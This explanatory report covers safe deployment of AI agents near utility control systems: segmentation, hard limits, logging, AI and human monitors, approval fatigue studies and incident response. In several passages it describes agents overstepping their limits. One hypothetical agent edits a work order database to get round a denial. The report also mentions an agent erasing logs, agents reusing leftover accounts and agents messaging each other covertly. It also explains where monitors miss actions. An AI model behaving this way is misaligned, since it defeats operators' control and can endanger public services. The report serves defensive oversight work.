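4. The AI then controlled the valves directly within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and staff could switch back to conventional control.

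In early 2022 the AI ran for 35 days, making one adjustment every 15 minutes (3,360 in total), without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Consecutive adjustments happen under similar conditions, so they are weaker evidence than 3,360 independent tests. The following year is stronger evidence, because the AI handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has now run for more than four years.

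This AI was a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, and it had a narrow task with numerical outputs. Engineers could check its valve movements against a simulator far more thoroughly than anyone can check an LLM agent's plans. The same order of steps still applies to an LLM agent, though its success rate may differ.

Before the rollout starts, an operator should write down which events will send an agent back to an earlier stage, since a team that has promised savings will find reasons to excuse a near miss. An agent that goes back one stage still provides some of the benefit. Many agents never need to do more than write drafts, because most of the saving comes from gathering the information, and a person can approve a good draft in a minute.

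### Keeping the agent apart from the equipment

Suppose a wastewater plant wants an agent to read factories' discharge notices and adjust the oxygen target in its tanks before a heavy load arrives. Conventional feedback control already regulates the air supply well, so the agent would only change the target. The operator might consider an LLM because the task involves reading text, but has reason to distrust its output because outsiders write that text.

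Segmentation means dividing a network so that traffic can pass between the parts only where the operator allows it. Here, the agent runs in its own zone in the office network and can contact only a relay in the buffer zone between IT and OT. The relay passes the requested target to the gateway, the only machine allowed to send it to the controller. Any other path to the controller, such as through a maintenance laptop connected to both networks, would bypass these restrictions, so engineers should search for such paths before the agent goes live.

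Segmentation limits and delays an intruder but may not stop one. In an isolated lab at the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised perimeter to the control network (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

Any code the agent runs should run in a sandbox that has no network access and that the software deletes after each task. The sandbox failures of 2026 are a reason to keep the other barriers even when the sandbox looks sound.

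The gateway and the controller then enforce hard limits that the agent can't change. If the normal target is 2.0 milligrams per litre, they might accept only values from 1.5 to 2.5 and a change of at most 0.1 per hour. A forged discharge notice could push the target only to the edge of that range, which would take at least five hours. The plant might waste electricity or treat ammonia less well in the meantime, but staff would have time to notice.

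Many plants back up these limits with a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and controller and shuts equipment down or closes a valve when a reading becomes dangerous. The agent should have no network path to this system, but it may still be able to affect it indirectly. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance could keep postponing the test of a safety valve. The operator should give the agent no control over such tests.

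ENEOS followed the same principle, and its manager told the conference that the AI was never the only safety barrier. But safety systems respond only to the hazards engineers designed them for. For example, an agent could leave a district without water while every reading at the pumping station stays within its safe range.

Where the agent runs also affects isolation. The IEEE Computer Society notes that hosting it locally reduces delays and keeps sensitive data within the plant's security boundary, but can cost more and be harder to run. If the agent runs on a cloud service, the plant has to keep working when the connection fails.

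### When stopping is not the safe state

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works well for a draft, which can wait for review, but a physical process continues after the agent stops and may get worse before a person responds.

An agent might start a pump to fill a storage tank, then halt because a reading looks odd, leaving the pump running. If the tank has room for another 600 cubic metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 150 cubic metres an hour, it will overflow in four hours unless something else stops the pump. Stopping the pump whenever the agent halts isn't always right either, because the tank might be nearly empty while the district needs water.

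The operator therefore has to choose a fallback for each action:

| Action | If the agent stops and everything stays as it is | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank | The pump runs until the tank overflows | A level switch stops the pump |
| Changing the oxygen target | The target still suits a load that has passed | The controller returns gradually to its normal target |
| Changing over from pump A to pump B | Both pumps may be off | The controller completes or reverses the changeover |
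| Reconfiguring antennas for a festival | The network keeps the festival settings | The settings expire and the earlier ones return |

In each case, conventional equipment carries out the fallback without the agent. For the oxygen target, the controller could require a valid message from the gateway every ten minutes. If none arrives, it moves the target back towards 2.0 at the usual 0.1 per hour, since a sudden change could disturb the process. This timer detects when the agent stops sending messages, but not when it keeps sending bad targets on time, so the hard limits are still necessary.

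Security responses can cause the same problem. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defence agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm trained by reinforcement learning on a replica of an industrial network. Its only input is six counts of network traffic. It can respond to a suspected intruder by resetting supervisory computers or the processes that run two water tanks. A reset renews credentials, which removes the intruder's access, but it can also briefly interrupt operations. The researchers left operational safety to future work, so the results don't show whether a real plant could tolerate the resets.

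### Versions and rollback

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a way to return an agent to a version known to behave well. An agent's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, tool descriptions, access policies and memory as well as its model, so the operator should save all of these together under one version number. If the operator restores the old model but keeps the current memory, a false note about a pipe will still mislead the agent.

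Rollback restores earlier software but doesn't undo actions already taken, such as dispatching a crew or draining a tank. Records that the agent changed in other systems also stay changed until someone corrects them. The operator should practise the rollback before bounded actions begin. If a vendor hosts the model, this practice will show whether the vendor still offers the earlier version.

### Should agents come closer to the equipment?

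Supporters of closer integration can point to the steam savings at ENEOS and to a shortage of experienced staff. Honeywell (2026) argues that less experienced staff could use its control-room platform, Experion Cognition, to run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The platform's agents make recommendations and some automated decisions. In several pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Honeywell demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi and planned to sell it from the third quarter of 2026. The company's announcement gives no rate of false predictions and doesn't specify what kind of AI model the agents use.

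Yokogawa is also installing what it calls autonomous-control agents, for example at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. But Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* says that generative AI can provide recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". So even some suppliers of autonomous control keep language models in an advisory role for now.

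Several OT security specialists think operators are moving too fast. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026), head of the OT security company Dragos, says early adopters are putting AI into control loops, and some are exploring agents for wind farms, solar farms and mines. He believes pressure from boards and investors is shortening tests. He also worries that an AI vendor could suddenly disappear, and that operators won't be able to find the cause of a failure because they record too little of what happens in OT.

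Some evidence supports the concern about records. The SANS Institute found in 2025 that only about one in eight organisations could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. Monitoring was weakest near controllers and field devices, where an agent's mistakes would have physical effects. Lee adds that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Those organisations probably also have larger budgets and more staff, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference.

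Andy Bochman, formerly of Idaho National Laboratory, is more sceptical still. In *AI Guardrails #4* (2026), he argues that only the best-resourced water utilities should even consider experimenting with agents in or near operations, and that the other 99% should wait. His main reason is that an authorised agent can drift or invent information without triggering conventional security monitoring. He formed this judgement after a conference, not through a study, but it fits the evidence that few operators can see what happens in their OT networks.

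Sources on both sides have something to sell. Honeywell and Yokogawa sell control systems, and Yokogawa sponsored the article about ENEOS. Dragos sells monitoring, and its *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) recommends the Dragos platform by name. Bochman works for West Yost, a consultancy that assesses risks for water utilities. Contributors to the joint OT guidance included the security companies Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, and the energy company BP.

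The two sides agree on testing the AI rigorously and keeping the ability to run without it, as ENEOS did and Lee recommends. They differ most over staffing. If an agent lets a plant replace retiring experts with novices, the plant may lose the people who could run it when the agent fails. CISA and its partners warn of this loss of manual skills. A plant that adopts an agent because it lacks experienced staff is therefore among the least able to manage without one.

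ENEOS has years of results, but they come from a narrow model that controls two valves, so they are weak evidence for trusting an LLM agent with pumps or breakers. For now, an LLM agent near OT should advise or draft, while conventional control or a narrow, well-tested model adjusts the equipment. A large operator with good monitoring and its own control engineers could reasonably try letting an agent take a few reversible actions within hard limits. A small utility has less to gain from such a trial and fewer people to notice when it goes wrong, so it would do better to stay with read-only advice until larger operators publish their results.

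## What should be monitored, and when must a person approve?

Even an agent that only gives advice or drafts work orders can mislead the staff who act on its output. The operator therefore needs a record of what the agent read and did, a way to notice when it goes wrong, and a rule for which actions require a person's approval. Monitoring and approval both take staff attention, and staff who have too much to check soon become less careful.

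### What a log entry should hold

For the agent that schedules pump maintenance, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it lets staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| User or trigger | District supervisor, with the work order number | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent identity | The pump agent's own identity | Which agent made the call |
| Version | Model, standing instructions and tool descriptions | Whether a recent change caused the problem |
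| Inputs and sources | A contractor's repair report; pump A's live reading at 14:02 | Where a false statement or planted instruction came in |
| Tool call | Isolate pump B at 14:30 for two hours | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Result | Gateway accepted the request; pump B stopped at 14:31 | What actually happened |
| Approval | Who approved, what the screen showed and how long the decision took | Whether anyone really considered the request |

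The decision time is easy to record and revealing. If staff approve most isolations within two seconds, they are not reading the requests.

Logs can grow quickly because the software resends the whole text so far to the model at every step. If a run has ten steps and each adds 2,000 words, saving the full text each time stores 110,000 words, of which 90,000 are repeats. Saving each piece once and referring to it later avoids the repeats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such storage-efficient methods, along with logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges.

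They also advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs. Otherwise an agent could erase the evidence, as the update agent did. The tools, the gateway and the policy decision point should therefore write the entries and send them to a separate store, using accounts that can add entries but not change them. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

The log can include the agent's own explanation of its actions, labelled as such. An investigator needs to know what the agent reported and that nobody has confirmed it.

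### Layers of monitoring

Fixed rules are the simplest way to monitor an agent. The software might raise an alert when the pump agent requests an isolation without an open work order or contacts an unfamiliar address. It can also compare the agent's current goal with the approved one before the agent acts. Staff can see at once why a rule raised an alert, but rules miss anything nobody foresaw.

Monitoring software can catch some of what the rules miss by learning an agent's normal behaviour and flagging departures from that baseline. If the leak agent averages six calls a run with a standard deviation of 1.5, an alert set at three standard deviations goes off at 11 calls. But an unusual leak may need 11 calls, so the alert may interrupt the agent just when its flexibility is useful. A baseline that updates itself can also treat a slow decline as normal. Comparing the agent's current behaviour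 with its behaviour at approval, as well as with last month's, makes this less likely.

A second language model can judge actions that no rule describes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one such reviewer works for the company's coding agent:

1. Actions that change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For everything else, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision before the action runs, and errs towards blocking.
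3. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about it at more length and makes a final decision.
4. A blocked agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' replies. A persuasive explanation therefore can't sway it, and instructions planted in a document don't reach it directly. But the reviewer also can't check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. At a utility, a reviewer built this way could not check whether pump A was running, so the operator would still need a fixed rule for that.

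Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff's agents, and the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. The same error could lead it to treat a supervisor's instruction to "sort out pump B" as approval to take the pump out of service.

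Rules, baselines and a second model are all ways to monitor what the agent does in software. An infrastructure operator can also check what happened to the equipment. If the agent reports that pump B has stopped, the operator can check the report against the motor's power draw and a downstream flow meter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, and plant measurements can provide a further check on those reports. The readings must reach the monitor without passing through the agent. The readings can still be wrong, and they usually reveal a harmful action only after it has begun.

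### Why most alerts will be false

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator's agents make 10,000 calls a day and five are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful calls finds 4.5 of them on average. If it also flags 1% of the 9,995 harmless calls, it produces about 100 false alerts, so only about one alert in 23 is real.

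Checking the alerts at ten minutes each would take more than 17 hours a day, or two people working full shifts every day of the year. They would see 22 false alerts for each real one and might reasonably start to assume that the next was false too. One minute each would take under two hours a day, but a minute is rarely enough to find out what is happening at a pumping station.

Changing the threshold exchanges one problem for another. The last two rows below apply Anthropic's measured error rates to the same invented day:

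| Monitor | False alerts a day | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | 850 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic's full review | 40 | 4.15 | 0.85 |

The full review removes about 95% of the quick check's false alerts, but it misses roughly one more harmful call every two days. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed call could cause.

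Operators can avoid much of this problem by raising alerts only for calls that can change something. If only 200 of the 10,000 calls can do so, and all five harmful calls are among them, the original monitor produces two false alerts a day instead of 100. This is optimistic, because an agent can also do harm by reading confidential data and revealing it. Still, a sensitive threshold for calls that change equipment and a less sensitive one for routine reads would use staff time better than a single threshold.

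CISA and its partners advise operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. In their example of a generator monitor, false alarms must be rare and give staff enough context to act on, to avoid tiring them. An operator could send control-room staff only the alerts that concern equipment and leave the rest to the security team.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats oversight as a limited resource. It compares a monitor that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The reviewer who receives 500 is more likely to approve actions without looking, even though most people would call that monitor safer. Reviewers in the study also agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A vendor's claim of "90% detection"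 therefore depends partly on who decided what counted as harmful, and an operator should label some examples from its own plant before it sets a threshold.

### Which actions need approval

The joint agentic guidance recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leaves the resulting classes to the operator. A water utility might use four:

| Class | When it applies | Examples |
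|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An error would do little harm and is easy to correct | Reading a sensor, saving a draft |
| Reviewed afterwards | An error would do limited harm, and staff can undo it in time | Provisionally reserving a crew for next week |
| Approved first | An error could do serious harm or would be hard to undo | Isolating a pump, sending customers a notice, deleting pipe records |
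| Forbidden | The possible harm is unacceptable, or the agent never needs the action | Changing a safety system, widening its own permissions |

Reversibility depends on timing as well as on the action, so reviewing an action afterwards works only if the review happens before the harm. An agent that starts a pump can easily stop it again, but if the tank overflows in four hours, a review the next morning is too late.

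Likelihood can help to decide how many automatic actions to sample, but it is a poor reason to skip approval for something irreversible.

One tool may also fall into different classes depending on how it is used. Isolating a pump for an hour while two spares are running is less serious than isolating the last pump in a district. The policy decision point can apply the rule to each call, using the call's values and the live state of the plant.

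The guidance leaves designers or operators to decide when a person must approve an action, because an agent that misreads a situation will usually misjudge the risk too. If it wrongly believes that pump A is running, isolating pump B looks routine. An attacker could also plant an instruction that describes a dangerous step as minor or already approved. An agent may ask for approval more often than the rule requires, but never less often.

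### What an approval request must show

A message asking "Isolate pump B for scheduled maintenance?" can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision because it leaves out the state of pump A. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems with agents that work on people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

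Approving an agent's step is a demanding job. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the approver has to judge the step as an expert, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and earlier actions. The paper finds that current interfaces don't support this. For an isolation, a useful request would show:

- the exact action in plant terms, such as "pump B off from 14:30 to 16:30"
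- the live state of everything it affects, with the time of each reading
- who asked for the work, and the work order
- the evidence behind the request, with any text from outsiders marked
- the worst plausible result, and how long it would take to undo
- what happens if the approver refuses or doesn't answer
- anything unusual, such as a second isolation in the same district that day.

The software should fill in these facts from the tool call and the plant's systems, not from the agent's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that rely on harmless-looking summaries or are designed to wear reviewers down. The agent's reasons can appear below the facts.

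Approvers also need more choices than yes and no. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who can change the values or add context. A control-room engineer could shorten the isolation to one hour instead of refusing it. The approval should cover only the values on the screen and expire after a few minutes, because the plant may have changed by then. If nobody answers, the software should treat the request as refused and apply the fallback chosen for that action.

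### How well people catch bad requests

Automation bias and approval fatigue can make approval much weaker than it looks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Approval fatigue sets in when people have confirmed so many harmless requests that they stop examining new ones.

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

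Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at a single step, although many may have just wanted a different plan.

Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, since it was making automated review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Still, the gap is so large that the result is hard to dismiss. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated reviewer is the better option, but points out that 11% of the harmful actions would still get through.

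People did better in a smaller study by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

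| Arrangement | How it worked | Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 40.3% |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven that overreached | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action beforehand | 66.8% |

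The automated reviewer referred every overreaching action to a person, but people approved nearly half of them. An operator that measures only its monitor's detection rate could greatly overestimate its protection. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and staff approve 46% of those, the two together stop slightly less than half of the harmful calls.

Standing rules also failed, but because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. An operator can avoid this by classifying as many actions as possible in advance as automatic or forbidden, and keeping "approved first" for the few that depend on circumstances.

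Yan's sessions were short, nothing real was at stake, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful. For instance, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so that comparison is less reliable. The plain-language descriptions and short sessions may partly explain why these participants did better than Anthropic's testers, but neither study tested this.

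Neither study took place in a control room. Control-room staff might catch more because they know their plant and live with the consequences of a bad decision, or less because they work nights and already deal with alarms from other systems. CISA and its partners warn that relying too much on automation weakens oversight and awareness of the plant's condition, but they give no catch rates.

Anthropic measured how people use its agents and found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, a result cited in the Singapore Consensus. These users may be watching the whole job instead of judging every step. A control room could support this with a live view of the agent's plan and a stop button.

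The best evidence for a particular operator would come from testing its own approvers. The operator could occasionally insert a harmful request that the gateway will block even if someone approves it, and tell staff in advance that such tests take place. If approvers catch only three of 20 test requests, the assessor should give human approval little credit for reducing risk when estimating the residual risk.

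### Can AI monitors do the job alone?

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. One practice is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems.

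An AI monitor can share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model, and an attacker can study the monitor in advance. Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

The usual objection to human monitoring is that people can't keep up. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models during tests because of the volume of data. The hypothetical operator with 10,000 calls a day would need about 21 people on eight-hour shifts to spend one minute on each. If staff instead checked 100 random calls a day, they would have only about a 5% chance each day of seeing any of the five harmful ones. A sample can show whether the monitor's judgements are sound, but it won't catch many harmful calls.

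The volume of calls is a reason to use AI monitors, but not to use them alone. Exact rules in the gateway can also check every call, and comparisons with plant measurements can check the effects. Neither method depends on a language model. Cybersecurity and AI experts who spoke to Johnson's publication also favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

Operators also need to test this combination before relying on it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, but using AI only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

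Despite its results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sound advice if they review carefully, but its own study shows that careful review is rare when prompts are frequent. Control room staff who receive three well-prepared requests a shift can probably examine each one properly. If an operator can't keep the number that low, it should withdraw some of the agent's permissions.

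## What should an operator do when an agent misbehaves?

Suppose at 2:10 a.m. the pump maintenance agent submits a request to isolate a pump that has no open work order. The policy decision point denies it, and the agent tries to edit the work order database so that the same request passes. The staff on shift have to stop the agent without interrupting the water supply. They don't yet know whether it is following a planted instruction or its own bad reasoning.

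The most relevant official advice is the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, which cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for developers and testers, but the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them.

The agencies define a "super intelligence" (SI) agent broadly enough to include the pump agent, though the pump agent is probably less capable than the agents they had in mind. As used in the practices, "super intelligence" doesn't imply a machine smarter than people.

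### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge of the agent. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

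The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system causes the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. The agencies also give examples of control incidents that involve no hacking, such as unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical actuators.

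The definition leaves out some failures that matter to a utility. For example, a closed work order might mislead the agent about pump A, so that it asks to isolate pump B. If a person approves, the district loses pressure even though the agent has broken no limit. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) uses a broader category, AI-induced incidents, which includes operational failures in critical infrastructure. An operator's response plan should use this category too. Staff shouldn't wait for a classification before they act, because the first steps are the same whether or not a planted instruction was involved, and finding out may take days.

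### Preparing: deciding who may stop what

Under the first two practices, an organisation writes a control policy that matches likely scenarios to responses, and builds ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. It also sets severity criteria, runs drills and brings in outside auditors. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They leave a common severity scale to future work, so a water utility would have to write its own:

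| Severity | Example | Immediate response | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The agent repeats a refused request through a second tool, which also refuses it | Suspend every tool that can change something; review the run that day | The agent's owner |
| Incident without physical effect | The agent edits a work order to get round a refusal | Revoke its credentials and stop its tasks | The owner, once security staff and OT engineers agree |
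| Service incident | The agent isolates the wrong pump and a district loses pressure | All of the above, and conventional or manual control | A senior executive, on the advice of all three |

A single refused request usually belongs in the weekly review of refusals. If the agent tries again, the first refusal counts as a near miss, because a tool with slightly weaker checks would have allowed the request.

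Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends listing an AI system's identities, keys and delegated rights in advance, and drawing one decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The tree could be short for the pump agent, because the pumps run without it. For an agent that reconfigures a mobile network during a festival, engineers first have to find out what the network does if the agent stops halfway through.

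### Why containment time matters more now

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, reports many US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims included critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, attackers are using the same methods and exploiting the same weaknesses as before, but they can now work faster, against more organisations and by more routes. An operator's own agent gives them another set of credentials to steal and another program to manipulate.

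The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01* reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. One company reported that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. If the person on call takes 10 minutes to read an alert, 15 to reach a manager who can approve a shutdown, and 10 to find someone who can revoke the key, 35 minutes pass before anyone can revoke it, and most of that time is spent getting permission and finding people.

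The FBI recommends deciding in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA also urges organisations to authorise containment beforehand.

Automatic containment suits an agent whose absence causes little disruption. If false alerts stop an agent twice a day, that can be acceptable for a maintenance agent but may not be for one that manages live traffic. An attacker could also trigger the stop deliberately, so the service must be able to continue without the agent. Control-room staff should therefore keep the decision to isolate plant equipment, while software can revoke the agent's own credentials immediately.

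Small operators have the most trouble responding to a misbehaving agent. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos points out that whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting supply. Thomas wants the government to fund shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional responders who understand industrial systems. Until that exists, a one-page list of what is safe to disconnect would help small operators more than another monitoring tool.

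### Responding: stopping the agent and keeping the plant running

For the pump agent, the staff on shift could work in this order:

1. Block the agent at the gateway. No further command from it can reach the equipment, even if the agent runs on a vendor's computers.
2. Put the pumps under conventional or manual control. Staff look for half-finished actions and complete or reverse each one, using the fallbacks they chose before deployment.
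3. Revoke the agent's credentials. The issuing service cancels current ones, refuses new ones and cancels any rights that the agent passed to other agents.
4. Stop its running tasks and sub-agents, and hold anything it has queued or scheduled.
5. Lock its memory and any folder it shares with other agents, so that they don't read what it wrote.

The operator should block the agent at the gateway before revoking its credentials, because revocation may not take effect immediately. A tool that checks only a credential's expiry time will keep accepting a five-minute credential until it expires. An agent that makes 30 calls a minute could make up to 150 more calls in those five minutes.

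Staff also have to replace secrets that the agent could have read, such as a password in a configuration file. Some of the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so cancelling only the credentials the operator issued may leave a way back in.

With a hosted agent, the operator can take the first three steps itself but needs the vendor for the fourth. Its plan should include a telephone number for the vendor that someone answers at night. The vendor's other responsibilities are partly unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the tasks for future work. Until that work is done, the contract has to specify what the vendor must do.

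### Keeping the evidence

The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Staff should pause the agent's machine and copy it before anyone restarts or deletes it, because the text the model was working from may exist nowhere else. They should also save the agent's memory, standing instructions, model version, access policies and tool calls, and the plant readings for the same period.

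Preserving evidence conflicts with the recommended practice of using single-use infrastructure to stop agents coordinating. Deleting a machine after each task also deletes the evidence on it. Whenever an alert is open, the software can avoid this by copying the machine to a separate store before deleting it.

Mismatched clocks can make events appear out of order. If the data historian's clock runs three minutes slow, for example, its records may show pump B stopping before the agent requested it, and investigators could wrongly clear the agent. Someone should record the difference between the clocks on the day of the incident, since a later correction could hide it.

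### Finding what the agent left behind

Johnson reports that the agencies want testers to search their environments for persistence mechanisms, meaning anything that lets an agent's activity continue after a shutdown, and for unauthorised channels between agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, had used a software package service to leave each other messages. An operator would need to look in its business systems and its plant as well:

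| Where to look | What the agent could have left | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and access policies | A new account, key or wider permission | Compare with the registry and the last approved policies |
| Scheduled jobs and queues | A task that starts next week | List every job created or changed under the agent's identity |
| Memory, shared folders, old reports | A note that steers a later run or another agent | Trace everything it wrote, and who has read it since |
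| Code and packages | An altered script or added component | Compare hashes with the approved versions |
| Controllers and gateway | A changed set point, limit or alarm threshold | OT engineers compare them with a saved configuration and inspect the equipment |
| Business records | Closed work orders, reserved crews, customer notices | The departments concerned review each entry |

The operator should start its search at the agent's first abnormal action, which may be much earlier than the alert. If the agent saved a false note three weeks ago, the operator needs to check every run that read it. An operator that can't reconstruct those runs may have to restore the agent's memory from an older copy and lose the useful entries made since.

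### Recovering: the conditions for a restart

Under the seventh practice, an organisation verifies and strengthens containment before it resumes an agent's work. Johnson adds that the guidance asks company executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. For a utility, that makes sense after a service incident, but sending every near miss to the chief executive would slow the work and discourage staff from reporting them.

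The person who decides could require that:

- the operator has replaced all the affected credentials and finished the search for leftover changes
- someone has fixed the control that failed, and someone else has tested the fix
- the agent, restarted repeatedly from the point in the record where it went wrong, no longer takes the harmful action
- the plant can run without the agent if staff have to stop it again that week
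- the agent returns at an earlier stage of the rollout, for instance drafting requests that staff submit.

Rerunning the whole task is a weak test because a rare failure may not recur. Rerunning the agent from a point in the original record helps because it recreates the unusual conditions. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.

Investigators may never find out why the model acted as it did. The operator should then decide whether to turn the agent back on based on what it can access. If the agent no longer has permission to write to the work order database, it can't repeat the edit through its own account. If its task needs that permission and nobody can explain the edit, the agent should stay off.

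### Reporting: who must hear about it, and when

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuing exchange of lessons among companies, researchers and governments. The October practices cover both, but they are voluntary and don't replace an operator's legal duties. The main ones are:

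| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does an incident caused by the operator's own agent count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Covered operators, to the national response team or authority | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of the notification | Yes, if it is significant |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | The provider, to the national authority; a deployer tells the provider first, then the authority | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, malfunctions count expressly |
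| CIP-008 (US electricity grid) | Grid companies, to the sector's information-sharing centre and CISA | One hour after deciding that an incident is reportable | Possibly; the rule covers a "malicious act or suspicious event" |
| CIRCIA (US, all critical sectors) | Covered operators, to CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident has occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Unsettled |

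NIS2 is the clearest because it defines an incident by its effect on data or services and requires no attacker. The early warning has to indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious cause, which would be pointless if only attacks counted. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. If the agent isolated a pump and left a district without water, that could well qualify. An edited work order that staff caught in time probably wouldn't, but the operator may report it voluntarily as a near miss.

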